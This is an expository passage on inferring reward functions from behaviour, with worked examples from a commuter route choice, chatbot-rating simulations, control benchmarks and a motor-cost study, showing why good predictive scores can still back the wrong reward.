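If the commuter's 20-, 25- and 30-minute roads have zero, one and two hills respectively, a reward that halves a road's probability for each extra five minutes gives the same probabilities as one that halves it for each hill. The two rewards give different probabilities once the city opens a flat 30-minute road.

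| Road | Time reward, old roads | Hill reward, old roads | Time reward, with new road | Hill reward, with new road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes, no hills | 57% | 57% | 50% | 36% |
| 25 minutes, one hill | 29% | 29% | 25% | 18% |
| 30 minutes, two hills | 14% | 14% | 12.5% | 9% |
| 30 minutes, no hills | – | – | 12.5% | 36% |

On the old roads, the two rewards have the same log-likelihood for any record of trips. With the same prior on the weight, they also have the same AIC, BIC, WAIC and PSIS-LOO. A recovery test that included both would reveal the problem, because it could do no better than chance at telling them apart.

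The test gives no such warning if the researcher never thought of hills. If the candidates are travel time and tolls, recovery may be nearly perfect and travel time may win easily, even though the commuter cares only about hills. Simulating from the winning reward would not expose the mistake either, because that reward reproduces the commuter's choices on the old roads.

If the commuter cares about hills, the weights already fitted imply that the hill reward would have an expected log-likelihood lead of 4 after roughly 22 trips with the new road available.

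### A good score with the wrong answer

A model can also predict the data well while giving a wrong estimate of the quantity the researcher cares about. Morandi and Viswanathan tested this in a 2026 study of chatbot ratings. They took 10,232 chatbot answers, 62.5% of which were good according to GPT-4 scores, and simulated which would get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, with dissatisfied users more likely to respond. Four models then estimated the percentage of good answers from the ratings alone.

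| Assumption about response rates | Leave-one-out elpd | Error in estimated quality |
|---|---|---|
| Vary by topic and satisfaction, informative priors | −133.6 | 7.7 points |
| Vary by topic only | −134.7 | 26.1 points |
| Vary by topic and satisfaction, weak priors | −135.1 | 32.5 points |
| Vary by satisfaction only | −220.9 | 22.2 points |

The first three models are within 1.5 of each other in elpd, too close to rank, but their errors range from 8 to 33 points. The satisfaction-only model scores clearly worse on leave-one-out, although its estimate of quality is the second best. Morandi and Viswanathan write that the simpler topic-only model sometimes scores better on leave-one-out than the model with informative priors, even though it misses the true quality. They publish no scores for such a case, so their broader claim that leave-one-out scores will on average favor the wrong model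 in problems like this goes beyond their evidence.

The table shows that outside information can matter more than the score. The model with informative priors did well because its priors were close to the truth. They centred the response rate of satisfied users on 7%, the average rate in the simulation. With inaccurate priors, the same model could have a good elpd and a bad estimate.

Morandi and Viswanathan recommend using leave-one-out and WAIC as diagnostics and judging models by how well they recover the hidden quantity in simulated data. For rewards, a recovery test could record which candidate feature set won, along with the error in each weight or in the predicted effect of a new toll.

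### Judging a reward by the behaviour it produces

Baimukashev and colleagues could evaluate their automated feature selection because they knew the demonstrators' true rewards. For each feature set, they trained a new controller to maximise the learned reward, then scored the controller with the task's true reward in ten simulations.

| Features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|---|
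| First-order state variables | −468 | 8 | −500 |
| Hand-picked | −214 | 93 | −500 |
| All candidates | −221 | 115 | −132 |
| Automatically selected | −217 | 455 | −135 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −157 | 500 | −74 |

The automatically selected features were the only ones that did well on all three tasks. Baimukashev and colleagues also compared the states each controller visited with those in the demonstrations. On Pendulum and Acrobot, the selected features gave a considerably closer match than the full set.

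This test measures something a likelihood score does not, because a controller that maximises the learned reward can reach states that are rare in the demonstrations. But it doesn't show that the selected features are right. The true reward in CartPole is one point for every step the pole stays up, and in Acrobot it is minus one point for every step before the target height. The candidate features went no higher than second order, so they could not represent either reward exactly, yet the learned CartPole reward produced nearly the right behaviour.

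The new controllers also ran in the same environments as the demonstrators. A learned reward that works there could fail if, for example, the cart became much heavier.

### What changed environments add

In Amin and Singh's example, someone in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square $x$. It may be that only $x$ is rewarding, or that a square $y$ on the way is also rewarding, but less so. Both rewards imply the same behaviour in the original maze. Moving the walls shows that $y$ is rewarding, and another layout shows that the person prefers $y$ when it is at most four steps away and $x$ is at least 11 steps away.

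Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities freely needs few environments. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by offering choices between pairs of states, then offers a choice between staying in each remaining state and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. Adjusting the odds of the gamble narrows down the state's value. For 100 states and a precision of 1% of the range, about 21 environments are enough, because each can test many states at once. The zero point and scale of the reward remain arbitrary.

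The proof assumes that the person always acts optimally and that the experimenter sees what they would do in every state. It also assumes that the reward stays the same when the environment changes, which may not be true of people.

Berniker, O'Brien and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of the Generalizability of Motor Costs*, tested that assumption with eight people, who pushed and pulled a handle to guide a moving cursor to a target. For each person, the researchers fitted a cost with squared terms for position, speed, force and the rate of change of force. They then used it to predict behaviour in a version with a virtual "cliff" that pulled the cursor down if it fell below the middle of the screen, and in two versions that added random disturbances. The points for hitting the target stayed the same.

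| Setting | Correlation between predicted and actual paths | Average height above the middle, actual | Average height, predicted | Significant mismatches out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cliff (used for fitting) | 0.97 | 1.8 cm | 1.7 cm | 19 |
| Cliff | 0.94 | 2.1 cm | 2.2 cm | 25 |
| Cliff, small disturbances | 0.88 | 3.7 cm | 5.3 cm | 29 |
| Cliff, large disturbances | 0.95 | 5.0 cm | 6.7 cm | 27 |

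The fitted costs correctly predicted that people would stay further from the cliff as the disturbances grew, but they overestimated how far. The last column counts significant differences on four measures for each person. These counts may exaggerate the problem, because the tests compared up to 200 human trials with 5,000 simulated ones and could detect small differences. Still, there were 19 significant differences even in the setting used to fit the costs, so their form was probably wrong.

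Berniker and colleagues could not tell whether people kept the same sense of effort across settings. The true cost function might include terms the model left out, people might need more practice to act optimally, or their cost functions might change with the task. A researcher who fits a reward in one environment and sees it fail in another faces the same uncertainty.

They suggest aiming for an "arbitrarily precise description" of behaviour, a more modest goal than finding the true cost. Any behaviour is optimal under some cost, such as one that penalises every departure from what the person did, so showing that people minimise a cost is not very informative. Researchers could instead use AIC, BIC or Bayes factors to compare candidate costs and keep refining the best one.

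Predictive criteria suit this goal well, but a reward function that penalises departures from recorded behaviour describes the record perfectly and gives no guidance in a new setting. A description is more useful if researchers also test it on environments left out of the fitting. For the commuter, they would fit each reward to trips made before the flat road opened and score it on trips made afterwards.
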